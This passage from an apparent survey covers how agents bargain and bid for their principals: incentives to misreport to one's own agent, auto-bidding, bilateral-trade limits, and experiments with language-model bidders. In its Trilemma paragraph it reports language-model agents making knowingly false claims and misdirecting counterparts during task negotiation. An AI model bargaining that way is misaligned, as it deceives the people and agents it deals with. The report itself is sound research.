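In a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan find the same incentive outside auctions. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 60 dollars a unit, and the market price is 120 dollars minus their total output. (These numbers are rescaled from their example.) Each firm reports its cost to its own agent, and the agents choose how much to produce.

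| Costs the firms report | Output of each | Price | True profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

An agent that knew the true cost would not make 30 units against a rival making 15, because it would earn more by making 22.5. But the agent takes the rival's output as given, while the firm can foresee that the rival's agent will cut back. By understating its cost, the firm commits its agent to a higher output than the agent would otherwise choose. The last row shows the equilibrium when both firms understate their costs, in which both earn less than if both had been honest.

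### Budgets and cost targets in online advertising

Advertisers already delegate in this way. An advertiser gives a platform a budget, or a target for the average cost of a sale, and the platform's automated bidder enters a separate auction for each search query. The bidder tries to maximize the total value it wins within that limit, often by bidding the same multiple of the advertiser's value on every query. Reporting a tighter limit than the real one seems only to restrict what the bidder can do.

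Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, give an example in which it helps. Two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete in second-price auctions for four queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to the second advertiser | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

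If both advertisers report honestly, there is an equilibrium in which their bidders use multiples of 0.7 and 0.91. The first advertiser wins queries 1 and 2 for 19.11 and cannot afford a third. If it instead reports a budget of 10, there is an equilibrium with multiples of 1 and about 0.22, in which it wins queries 1, 2 and 3 for 10. Its value rises from 42.1 to 72.1 at about half the cost. This happens because its higher bids raise the rival's price for queries 3 and 4 together to 50, just over the rival's budget.

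The advertiser could also have won those three queries by reporting its true budget of 20. With that budget, multiples of 1 and 0.4 form another equilibrium, in which it pays 18.40 for them. Whether lying helps the advertiser therefore depends on which equilibrium the bidders would have reached after an honest report. Alimohammadi and colleagues call an auction incentive-compatible only if every equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as every equilibrium after a false one. Both first-price and second-price auctions fail this standard, for budgets and for cost targets.

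Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider this standard too strict because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of a lie. They compare the worst results of each, and separately the best, and prove that in second-price auctions an advertiser cannot improve either by misreporting its cost target. When an advertiser reports a stricter target, there is always an equilibrium in which it wins no more than it did before, so the lie cannot improve its worst result. If bidders must use the same multiple for all queries, the proof covers only two advertisers. The result does not cover budgets.

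An advertiser can still gain if its lie moves the market from a poor equilibrium to a better one. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, construct a second-price market where this happens. One advertiser reports a stricter target, so its bidder lowers its bids. A competitor that shares an item with this advertiser then lowers its bids too, because winning the whole item would break its own target. The lower bids make some items cheaper for a third advertiser, which uses the savings to bid more elsewhere. The competitor now pays more for its other items and has to give up part of the shared one, so the first advertiser ends up with more than before. An advertiser would need to know a great deal about the market to plan such a lie. Li and Tang's evidence comes from constructed and simulated markets, so it shows that the gain is possible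 but not how often real advertisers obtain it.

First-price auctions do better in Li and Tang's model, where reporting the true target is a dominant strategy. Alimohammadi and colleagues get a similar result only if the platform makes each bidder use a single multiple for all queries. Using a single multiple is not an agent's best strategy in a first-price auction, so an advertiser may try to get around the rule by splitting one campaign into several with different limits.

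### The most a false report can gain

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives an exact formula for the gain when the rivals' play stays fixed. Treat the agent as a rule $\pi$ that turns a report $t$ into an action $\pi(t)$, such as a bid. Let $U(a \mid \theta)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ to a principal whose true type is $\theta$, and let $A$ be the set of actions that some report would produce. The most the principal can gain by misreporting is

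$$G(\theta) = \max_t U(\pi(t) \mid \theta) - U(\pi(\theta) \mid \theta),$$

and the agent's regret over the actions in $A$ is

$$W(\theta) = \max_{a \in A} U(a \mid \theta) - U(\pi(\theta) \mid \theta).$$

Dube proves that $G(\theta) = W(\theta)$. The set $A$ contains exactly the actions $\pi(t)$ that some report $t$ produces, so the two maxima are equal, and both formulas subtract the same honest payoff. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when the honest report produces the best action that any report could produce. Huang and colleagues' assumption about their language-model proxies is safe for users only under this condition.

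The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful in practice because it turns a question about the principal's motives into one about the agent. An operator can investigate that question by entering different reports and comparing the resulting actions. An agent that gives its principal no reason to lie may still be a bad one, though. For example, if it bids 10 dollars whatever the principal reports, the report has no effect, whether it is honest or not.

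Now take an agent that simply bids the reported value. In a second-price auction that is the best bid, so $W = 0$ and the principal should be honest. In a first-price auction, suppose that she values the item at 200 dollars and that the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/300$ and earns

$$\frac{(200 - b)\,b}{300}$$

on average, which is highest at $b = 100$, where it equals 33.3 dollars. An honest report makes the agent bid 200, which earns nothing, so she gains 33.3 by reporting 100. The revelation principle relies on a program that does the agent's strategic lying for it, and this agent leaves that work to its principal.

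Here the first-price auction rewards lying and the second-price auction doesn't, the reverse of what happens with learning agents. Dube concludes that the incentive depends on the agent rather than on the auction format, and treats Kolumbus and Nisan's result as another case of the theorem. The theorem covers that result only if an "action" means a whole way of playing the series of auctions, with the rivals' reactions included. The user who values the item at 40 would gain nothing by lying if the rival's bids stayed fixed. When she is honest, the rival's agent bids between 40 and 50, so winning would cost her about 45. She gains 13 dollars by lying only because the lie lowers those bids. An operator who tests a learning agent against recorded bids could therefore wrongly conclude that users have no reason to lie.

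### Limits on what an agent may bid

Developers may want to restrain an agent, for example with a cap on its bids. Dube proves that a limit which only removes possible actions cannot do all of the following at once:

- make the honest report lead to something other than the best action
- keep honesty optimal
- leave the best action reachable through some report

The proof assumes a single best action, $a^*$. If $a^*$ is still reachable and honesty is optimal, the honest report must earn as much as $a^*$. No other action earns that much, so the honest report must produce $a^*$, and the limit has not caused it to be replaced by another action.

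Take the same first-price auction, but with an agent that bids half of the reported value, which is the best bid for an honest principal. The developer adds a soft cap that leaves bids up to 40 alone and counts only 40% of anything above that:

$$c(b) = 40 + 0.4\,(b - 40) \quad \text{for } b > 40.$$

A principal who honestly reports 200 gets a bid of 100, which the cap turns into 64. Her average payoff falls from 33.3 to $136 \times 64/300 = 29.0$. If she reports 380 instead, the agent bids 190, the cap turns that into 100, and she is back at 33.3. Stricter caps change how much of the loss a lie can recover:

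| Limit | Final bid after an honest report | Honest payoff | Best payoff from any report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Soft cap | 64 | 29.0 | 33.3 (report 380) |
| Soft cap, with no final bid above 80 | 64 | 29.0 | 32.0 (report 280) |
| No bid above 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

The soft cap costs an honest principal 4.3 dollars, and she can recover all of it by lying. With the extra ceiling at 80, she can recover only 3.0 dollars. The hard cap at 40 costs her 12 dollars and gives her no reason to lie. Dube proves more generally that moving the honest action a given distance from the best one costs the principal at least a certain amount, and that the design of the limit determines how much of that cost she can recover with a false report.

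The soft cap rewards lying because it acts after the agent has chosen its bid. This makes it a poor compromise, since it restrains only the principals who tell the truth. An agent that took the cap into account would submit 190 for an honest principal, and the final bid would be 100. She would have no reason to lie, but the cap would no longer restrain the bid. If the developer wants lower bids, the agent should choose the best bid from an allowed set. With a maximum of 40, the agent bids 40 for an honest principal, and she can't do better by lying. The same holds for any allowed set, because the honest report produces the best action in it.

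A principal can exploit such a cap only if she knows how her agent works. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) had already described a user whose agent subtracts a built-in penalty from some options before choosing among them. If the user knows the penalty and the available options, she can offset the penalty by overstating how much she likes the options it affects. If she is unsure which options are available, her correction may backfire. The bidder who reports 380 runs a similar risk. If the developer removes the cap without telling her, the agent bids 190 for an item worth 200 to her, and her average payoff drops to 6.3 dollars, compared with the 33.3 dollars she would have earned by reporting honestly.

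These calculations also hold the rival's bids fixed. This assumption makes no difference in a second-price auction where agents bid the reported value. If every principal can still reach their best bid under the cap, they can all inflate their reports and get the same result as without the cap. Dube leaves open whether everyone inflating their reports is an equilibrium in other auctions.

### A test on 25 language models

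In July 2026, Dube tested 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as the agent in this first-price auction. Dube instructed each model to maximise its client's expected surplus and did not mention the soft cap. Dube then asked each model for a bid at each of 25 reported values between 50 and 650, applied the cap to the bids, and calculated how much clients with true values from 100 to 300 could gain by misreporting.

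Clients of every model could gain by misreporting their value. Seventeen models always bid half of the reported value, up to a ceiling of 300, so the average gain was the same for all of them, 5.79 dollars. The best report averaged 1.76 times the true value. The gain was 12 cents for a client with a value of 100 and 14.40 dollars for one with a value of 300. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average gain, 2.24 dollars, because it bid less precisely, not because it served honest clients better.

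Once a model bids half of the reported value, the formula for the cap determines the gain, so the 17 identical results amount to a single finding, that these models can work out the best bid in a simple auction. No human clients took part, so the test does not show whether people would notice the incentive to misreport or work out which false value to report.

A second-price version isolates the effect of the cap, because honest reporting would be optimal without it. Dube tested five models in this version, and they bid the full reported value. With the cap, the best report averaged 1.54 times the true value.

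Dube also tried two ways of letting the same five models choose within a limit in the first-price auction. In one, the instructions disclosed the formula for the cap. In the other, the model chose from four allowed bids, equal to a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of the reported value. The table gives the average gain from misreporting, in dollars:

| Model | Cap not disclosed | Formula disclosed | Choice of four bids |
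|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 8.98 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 14.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.50 | 9.39 |

Disclosing the formula removed nearly all of the incentive to misreport for two models but increased it for the other three, which overcorrected. Four models picked the right bid from the menu. GPT-4o usually chose three-quarters of the reported value, so its clients would have done best to understate their values by about a third. The menu offered different bids from those the cap allows and didn't require the models to do the cap's arithmetic, so picking the right bid from it is weak evidence that they could handle a more complicated limit.

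When Dube applied the hard cap of 40 to the bids already collected, the gain from misreporting was zero for all 25 models, but clients lost 16.2 dollars on average compared with the best uncapped bid. Real auctions have more rivals, and an agent seldom knows how their bids are distributed. Dube suggests that safety limits on language models can create the same incentive to misreport, but the experiment tested only a cap that Dube imposed, not a limit that a developer had built in.

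## Bargaining between agents with private valuations

When the cowboy's agent bought the bicycle, it and the seller's agent had to agree on a price without an auctioneer. Each had a private limit and a reason to hide it. If a buyer who would pay up to 60 dollars refuses to pay more than 45, and a seller who would accept 50 refuses to take less than 65, they miss a trade that would have gained them 10 dollars between them.

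### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can prevent such losses entirely. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, both risk-neutral. Each knows its own valuation but only the probable range of the other's. If the two ranges overlap and every valuation within them is possible, no procedure has an equilibrium that does all of the following:

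- produces a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does
- leaves every buyer and every seller expecting to do at least as well as by walking away
- needs no money from outside

By the revelation principle, this covers sealed offers, mediators and any amount of haggling.

Under the VCG mechanism, trade requires an outside subsidy. Suppose a bicycle is worth 60 dollars to the buyer and 40 to the seller. The buyer pays 40, which is the loss she causes the seller, and the seller receives 60, which is the benefit to the buyer. Each gains the full 20 dollars that the trade creates, so neither has a reason to lie, but someone else has to supply the 20-dollar difference between the payments. Other payment rules don't solve the problem. As in an auction, the rule for who trades determines how much more an eager trader must gain than a reluctant one, because the eager trader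 could copy the reluctant one's report. A designer could recover the subsidy only by charging for participation, and then the traders with the least to gain would stay away.

The theorem requires that every valuation in the range be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite show why with an example in which the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade between them.

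### How much is lost

Suppose the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 100 dollars. A trade is worthwhile half the time and then gains the pair 1/3 on average, so full efficiency would yield 1/6, or 16.67 dollars per pair. In this case, Myerson and Satterthwaite reduce all the requirements on a procedure to one inequality,

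$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \left(v - c - \tfrac12\right) p(v,c)\,dc\,dv \ge 0,$$

together with the condition that a trader's chance of trading never falls as it becomes keener. Here $p(v,c)$ is the probability of a trade. The inequality means that among pairs who trade, the average gap between value and cost must be at least 1/2. Since the average over all worthwhile trades is only 1/3, some of them have to go, and the cheapest to give up are those with the smallest gaps. If pairs trade only when the gap is at least $g$, the average gap among them is $(1+2g)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $g = 1/4$. The best possible average gain is therefore

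$$\int_{1/4}^{1} x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{9}{64},$$

or 14.06 dollars, about 84% of the full 16.67. The pair misses 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

A simple procedure achieves this. In Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, both sides submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the seller asks $\tfrac23 c + \tfrac14$ and the buyer bids $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}$. To check the buyer's side, note that the seller's asks fall evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, so a bid of $b$ earns the buyer an amount proportional to

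$$\int_{1/4}^{b}\left(v - \frac{a+b}{2}\right)da,$$

which is highest at $b = \tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}$. The bid reaches the ask exactly when $v - c \ge \tfrac14$. A seller with a cost of 40 dollars asks 51.67. A buyer with a value of 100 bids 75 and gets the bicycle for 63.33, while a buyer with a value of 60 bids 48.33 and goes home without it.

Cruder procedures do nearly as well in this example:

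| Procedure | Average gain per pair | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | 16.67 | 100% |
| Sealed offers, split the difference | 14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 dollars | 12.50 | 75% |
| One side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 12.50 | 75% |

The fixed price makes honesty a dominant strategy, whereas splitting the difference works only if both agents know the likely range of valuations and expect the same equilibrium. In one equilibrium, buyers always bid 0, sellers always ask 100, and nobody trades. The agent who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer gains twice as much on average as the other agent. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a fairer version in which a coin toss decides who makes the offer.

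The 84% figure depends on the uniform distribution. The loss can be larger for other distributions, but *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) proves that the best feasible procedure always achieves at least half of the full gain. The problem also shrinks as more traders join. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes Preston McAfee's rule for markets with several buyers and sellers. The rule makes honesty a dominant strategy and loses at most the least valuable trade.

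Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make searching, negotiating and writing contracts much cheaper. That should bring many more buyers and sellers together, but it won't remove the loss when any two of them bargain. Myerson and Satterthwaite already assume that communication is costless. The loss comes from the incentive to hide a valuation, and faster negotiation doesn't weaken that incentive.

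### Lies about work to be done

Agents can also bargain without money, by exchanging tasks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, ask when an agent gains by lying about its workload. The agent might hide a task, claim a phantom task that doesn't exist, or claim a decoy task, which it also invents but can produce if challenged.

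Suppose two couriers each have one parcel for a far house, a 6-kilometre round trip from the depot, and one for a near house, a 2-kilometre round trip in the opposite direction. Alone, each would ride 8 kilometres. If both are honest, each takes one house, and they toss a coin for the near one, so each rides 4 kilometres on average. Now suppose the first courier falsely claims to have another parcel for a village beyond the near house, a 10-kilometre round trip. The second courier won't take that side, since it would be a longer ride than working alone. The first courier therefore gets the near house and rides 2 kilometres.

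The couriers can remove this incentive by drawing lots for the whole load, with the odds set so that both expect the same saving. Honest couriers then each have a 50% chance of riding 8 kilometres, so each still averages 4. The liar claims to face 16 kilometres alone, so it must take the load with probability 3/4 to equalise the savings, which raises its real average to 6 kilometres. When the other courier draws the load, the liar must hand over a parcel that doesn't exist.

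A decoy would survive that check, because the courier could quickly wrap an empty box, but it still wouldn't help the courier here. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that when agents draw lots for the whole load, no lie helps if an extra task never adds more work to a set of tasks than to any subset of it. This condition holds for couriers on roads without loops. On roads with loops, a decoy can benefit the liar if its address is on the liar's own route but would require a detour on the combined round.

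This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite. Combining the couriers' loads never increases the total distance, so they always know they should cooperate and only have to agree on the terms. Bicycle traders would be in the same position if every buyer valued the bicycle more than every seller did.

Hiding a task usually gains a courier nothing when the couriers draw lots for the deliveries, because it still has to deliver the hidden parcel itself. In other settings, the other agent may do the hidden task by accident. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which one of two agents stacking blocks understates what it wants, and the other's moves happen to achieve the rest. The lie benefits the agent that tells it under every negotiation protocol they consider.

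### Proving a valuation

So far, agents could claim any valuation or workload. If an agent can prove its claims, others can also learn from its silence. Suppose bicycles are worth anything from 0 to 100 dollars to buyers, and each seller has a mechanic's report showing the true value. If no seller showed the report, buyers would pay the average of 50, so every seller with a bicycle worth more than that would show the report. Buyers would then expect the remaining bicycles to be worth 25 on average, which gives the better half of those sellers a reason to show their reports too. This continues until buyers assume that a seller who shows no report has the worst bicycle. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) credits this "unraveling" argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

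The argument works because sellers of good bicycles want buyers to know the truth. But a buyer who proves that she would pay 80 dollars can expect a price of 80. Suppose the seller has no use for the bicycle and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Without evidence, the seller asks 50 dollars, and buyers gain 12.50 on average. If buyers can prove their valuations, there is an equilibrium in which the seller takes silence to mean 100, every buyer proves her exact valuation, and no buyer gains anything, so the ability to prove a preference has made buyers worse off. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that this can happen in a broad class of cases where the other side would exploit the truth.

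Other equilibria are better for the buyer, especially if she can prove a range instead of an exact number. If buyers who value the bicycle at less than 50 dollars prove only that, the seller's best price for them is 25. Buyers who value it between 25 and 50 can now buy at a profit, those above 50 still pay 50, and the seller makes more sales. Buyers' average gain rises to 15.63 dollars. An agent that can prove facts about its principal should therefore reveal only enough to lower the price.

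### Disclosing only if the other side does

If both agents proved their valuations and then traded at the midpoint, they would make every worthwhile trade. But the agent that proves its valuation first lets the other demand nearly all the gain from the trade. For example, a seller that has seen proof that the buyer values the good at 100 dollars will ask for 99.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let agents disclose private information conditionally. Their model extends program equilibrium, in which each principal submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. A buyer's program might reveal her valuation only if the seller's program would reveal the seller's cost and accept a price midway between the two. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such commitments can make outcomes fully efficient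 without a mediator. They also construct programs that achieve this in an approximate equilibrium, where no principal could gain more than a small amount by submitting a different program.

In the uniform example, conditional disclosure would raise the average gain per pair from 14.06 to 16.67 dollars, but buyers with values above about 85 and sellers with costs below about 15 do better if nobody discloses. A buyer with a value of 100, for example, would gain 25 dollars on average with disclosure, compared with 28.13 when both sides make sealed offers and she can hide her value. To get these buyers and sellers to disclose, the programs have to threaten something worse than ordinary bargaining, such as refusing to trade with anyone who stays silent.

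*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research showing that agents that can simulate one another may cooperate more but may also find new ways to threaten each other. It also notes that early constructions in program equilibrium were brittle because they required the two programs to match exactly.

### What an agent cannot prove

An agent's code shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what its principal wants. Suppose a buyer would pay 100 dollars for a bicycle but gives her agent a limit of 60. A seller who reads the code learns the limit, but not what the bicycle is worth to her. She has misreported her valuation to her own agent, and inspection makes the false report more effective because the seller can see that the agent will not pay more than 60. Better evidence of her valuation would have to come from outside the code, such as another shop's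 written offer to sell the same model for 60 dollars.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) explains that the unravelling argument often fails when agents can verify only some of their claims. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can be an equilibrium only if proof never costs more than it is worth to the person providing it. If a mechanic's report costs 10 dollars, the owners of bicycles worth 5 and 8 dollars both stay silent. Ignorance has a similar effect, because a seller cannot tell whether an agent that learned about its principal in a ten-minute interview is hiding her limit or doesn't know it.

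True statements can mislead too. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player who picks the move with the best guaranteed result. In a small example, the opponent truthfully commits to one of its later moves. This raises the guaranteed result on a branch the cautious player would otherwise have avoided, so the player takes it, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

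Language-model agents bargain with both false claims and misleading truths. In *Trilemma* (2026), pairs of agents had to agree on who would do which task, and in most runs both wanted the same one. Of the 135 agents that pursued that task, 41 made false claims, and 20 of those had noted in their reasoning beforehand that the claim was false. Another 66 misdirected the other agent without making a specific false claim. For example, an agent might admit that someone was badly unprepared for the task but present it as a "chance to grow and learn". Even with these tactics, only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid assignment. The rest failed mainly because neither agent would concede.

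### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

In Anthropic's Project Deal, published in April 2026, agents bargained over goods that people owned. In the run that counted, 69 agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone in that run and one other. In the other two runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

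The two mixed runs assigned people to Opus or Haiku at random, so they allow a fairly clean comparison of the models. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Buyers with Opus also paid $2.45 less for the same item, which is close to what sellers with Opus gained. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, let several interested buyers bid the price up, and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. Anthropic notes that the price estimates include only completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was better at finding promising partners.

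Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. In the survey, they ranked their results from the four runs without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but a sample this small could also have missed a moderate ability to tell the results apart. Participants got different goods in each run, and whether they liked those goods probably affected their rankings more than two or three dollars per item. A real customer would see only one result, so she would find it even harder to discover that her agent was weak.

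Some participants had asked for hard bargaining ("negotiate hard and lowball at first") and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

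This result is weaker evidence than the comparison between models. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, and the estimates are imprecise. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a useful advantage if real. Anthropic notes that the finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions to their agents did affect the results. In Project Swap, the company's later book exchange, the model again mattered more than the instructions.

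### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Project Deal shows who got the better price, but not how many worthwhile trades the agents missed. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) could measure this in *Choose Your Agent* because they assigned the valuations. Their results come from 243 people, recruited online, who played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and private values for them. The players took turns proposing exchanges, such as 7 red chips for 3 green. After nine turns, the researchers could compare each group's gain with the maximum possible. In an earlier study with the same game, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the maximum.

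Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On every turn, players could use the help or act alone.

| Kind of help | What the model did | Change in the group's share of the maximum | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move that the player could change | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own draft | +2.6 points | 15% |
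| Delegate | Made the move without asking | +8.4 points | 19% |

The remaining 21% preferred no help. Only the delegate appeared to improve results, and the evidence for that is modest. If the delegate had no effect, the chance of seeing a difference that large would be 3.3%, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The comparison also relies on groups from a different study.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter" in the other two conditions. Players with an adviser changed 29% of the proposals they asked it for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of players with a coach revised their offer after hearing its comments. When responding to other people's offers, players stuck to their first decision 96% of the time.

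Their data only partly fit this explanation. If people were spoiling the adviser's suggestions, the trades from those suggestions should have been worse than the delegate's. They were almost as good, with an average joint gain of 3.20 compared with 3.29, and nearly equal in number. The larger difference was in trades that players proposed without help, which gained 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved the whole market, but acknowledge that better bargainers may have been more likely to act alone when the alternative was to hand over control.

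The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took about 10 seconds to respond. Players with an adviser or a coach then had to read the reply and decide what to do with it, whereas a delegate had already made the move.

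## Language-model agents in auctions: truthfulness, collusion and fake identities

An agent that haggles must decide how much of its principal's valuation to reveal. In a second-price auction, it can bid the full valuation because truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Researchers can test whether language models bid truthfully by assigning each agent a valuation and comparing it with the agent's bid.

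### Do agents bid what the item is worth?

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two of Meta's smaller models. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 for the bidder with the highest valuation every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its other bids for that bidder ranged from 75 to 100. These errors cost the bidder nothing, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price. The bidder with the highest valuation won all 60 auctions, so an operator who looked only at the winners would have missed the difference between the models. Every auction used the same valuations, so Llama 4 Scout's perfect record shows consistency on only one problem.

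*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people under several auction rules. The table, from the September 2026 version, shows the average distance between the actual bid and the bid theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. A dash means there were too few usable bids. "Related" valuations share a common component, so they tend to be high or low together.

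| Auction | People | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 38.2 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 54.9 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related valuations | 9.3 | 53.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Ascending, related valuations | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – |
| Ascending, related valuations, exits hidden | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – |

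Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from published statistics, so small differences between the models and people mean little. In the sealed auctions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made errors about as large as people's, but often in the opposite direction. People mostly bid too much in second-price auctions, while 81% of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's were bids below the valuation.

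GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly when it knew its valuation. When the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of its value, the model's error rose to 15% under second-price rules and 30% under first-price rules. The winner of such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the most, so a bidder has to allow for that in advance.

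More recent models seem to handle the simple case well. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) report in *Engineering Simplicity* that a more capable group of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, already bid close to truthfully. The five models that Dube tried in a second-price auction in July 2026 also bid the full reported value. None of these studies covers the models released in autumn 2026, but those would probably not do worse on such an easy problem.

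### What helps an agent that bids badly

For their main experiment, published in September 2026, Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes. Each bidder had a valuation between 0 and 49 dollars and wrote a short plan before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below the valuation to leave a profit. This is sensible in a first-price auction, but the models did it whatever the auction rule. GPT-4o planned to bid low in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions. In theory, bidders in a third-price auction should bid above their valuation.

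An ascending auction, which is obviously strategyproof, reduced these errors. GPT-4o's average underbid fell from 3.30 dollars to 50 cents, and that of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 5.30 dollars to 30 cents. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash had less room to improve, and improved by about 40 cents each. The format requires many more decisions, though. With the price rising in 50-cent steps, a bidder who values the item at 40 dollars has to answer about 80 times instead of once. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the price-by-price answers, so it recorded no bids.

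Describing a sealed auction as if it were an ascending one takes less work than running an ascending auction, but it is less reliable. When Shah and colleagues tried it, GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed format and added different texts to the rules:

| Added text | Average error before (dollars) | Average error after (dollars) |
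|---|---|---|
| What happens if the bid wins and if it loses | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Think about the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Think about what the others will bid | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| You are risk-averse | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The first two texts included the fact that the agent's bid does not set the price it pays. Telling the agent to think harder without giving it that fact helped little, and having it think about rivals made things worse, because its best strategy does not depend on their bids. The evidence is modest, since none of these texts has a significant effect in a stricter test that treats the four models as four observations.

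The last row matters for an agent that has learned its principal's attitude to risk. When a bidder knows what the item is worth to her, that attitude should not affect her bid in a second-price auction. An agent with a general instruction to be cautious may apply it anyway and bid worse than an agent with no information about her attitude to risk.

An operator can't rely on the agents' explanations to find out which text worked. Bids improved after the agents read that the bid doesn't set the price, yet none of their 600 plans repeated the point. The worst-case instruction raised the share of plans that mentioned the worst case from 2% to 43%, with no clear change in the bids.

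### Matching without money

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, June 2026) tested five rules for allocating things such as school places without payments. Five agents each had a true ranking of five schools, nurseries or employers and could submit a different one. Each agent knew the others' preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each played every combination of rule, setting and preferences 100 times.

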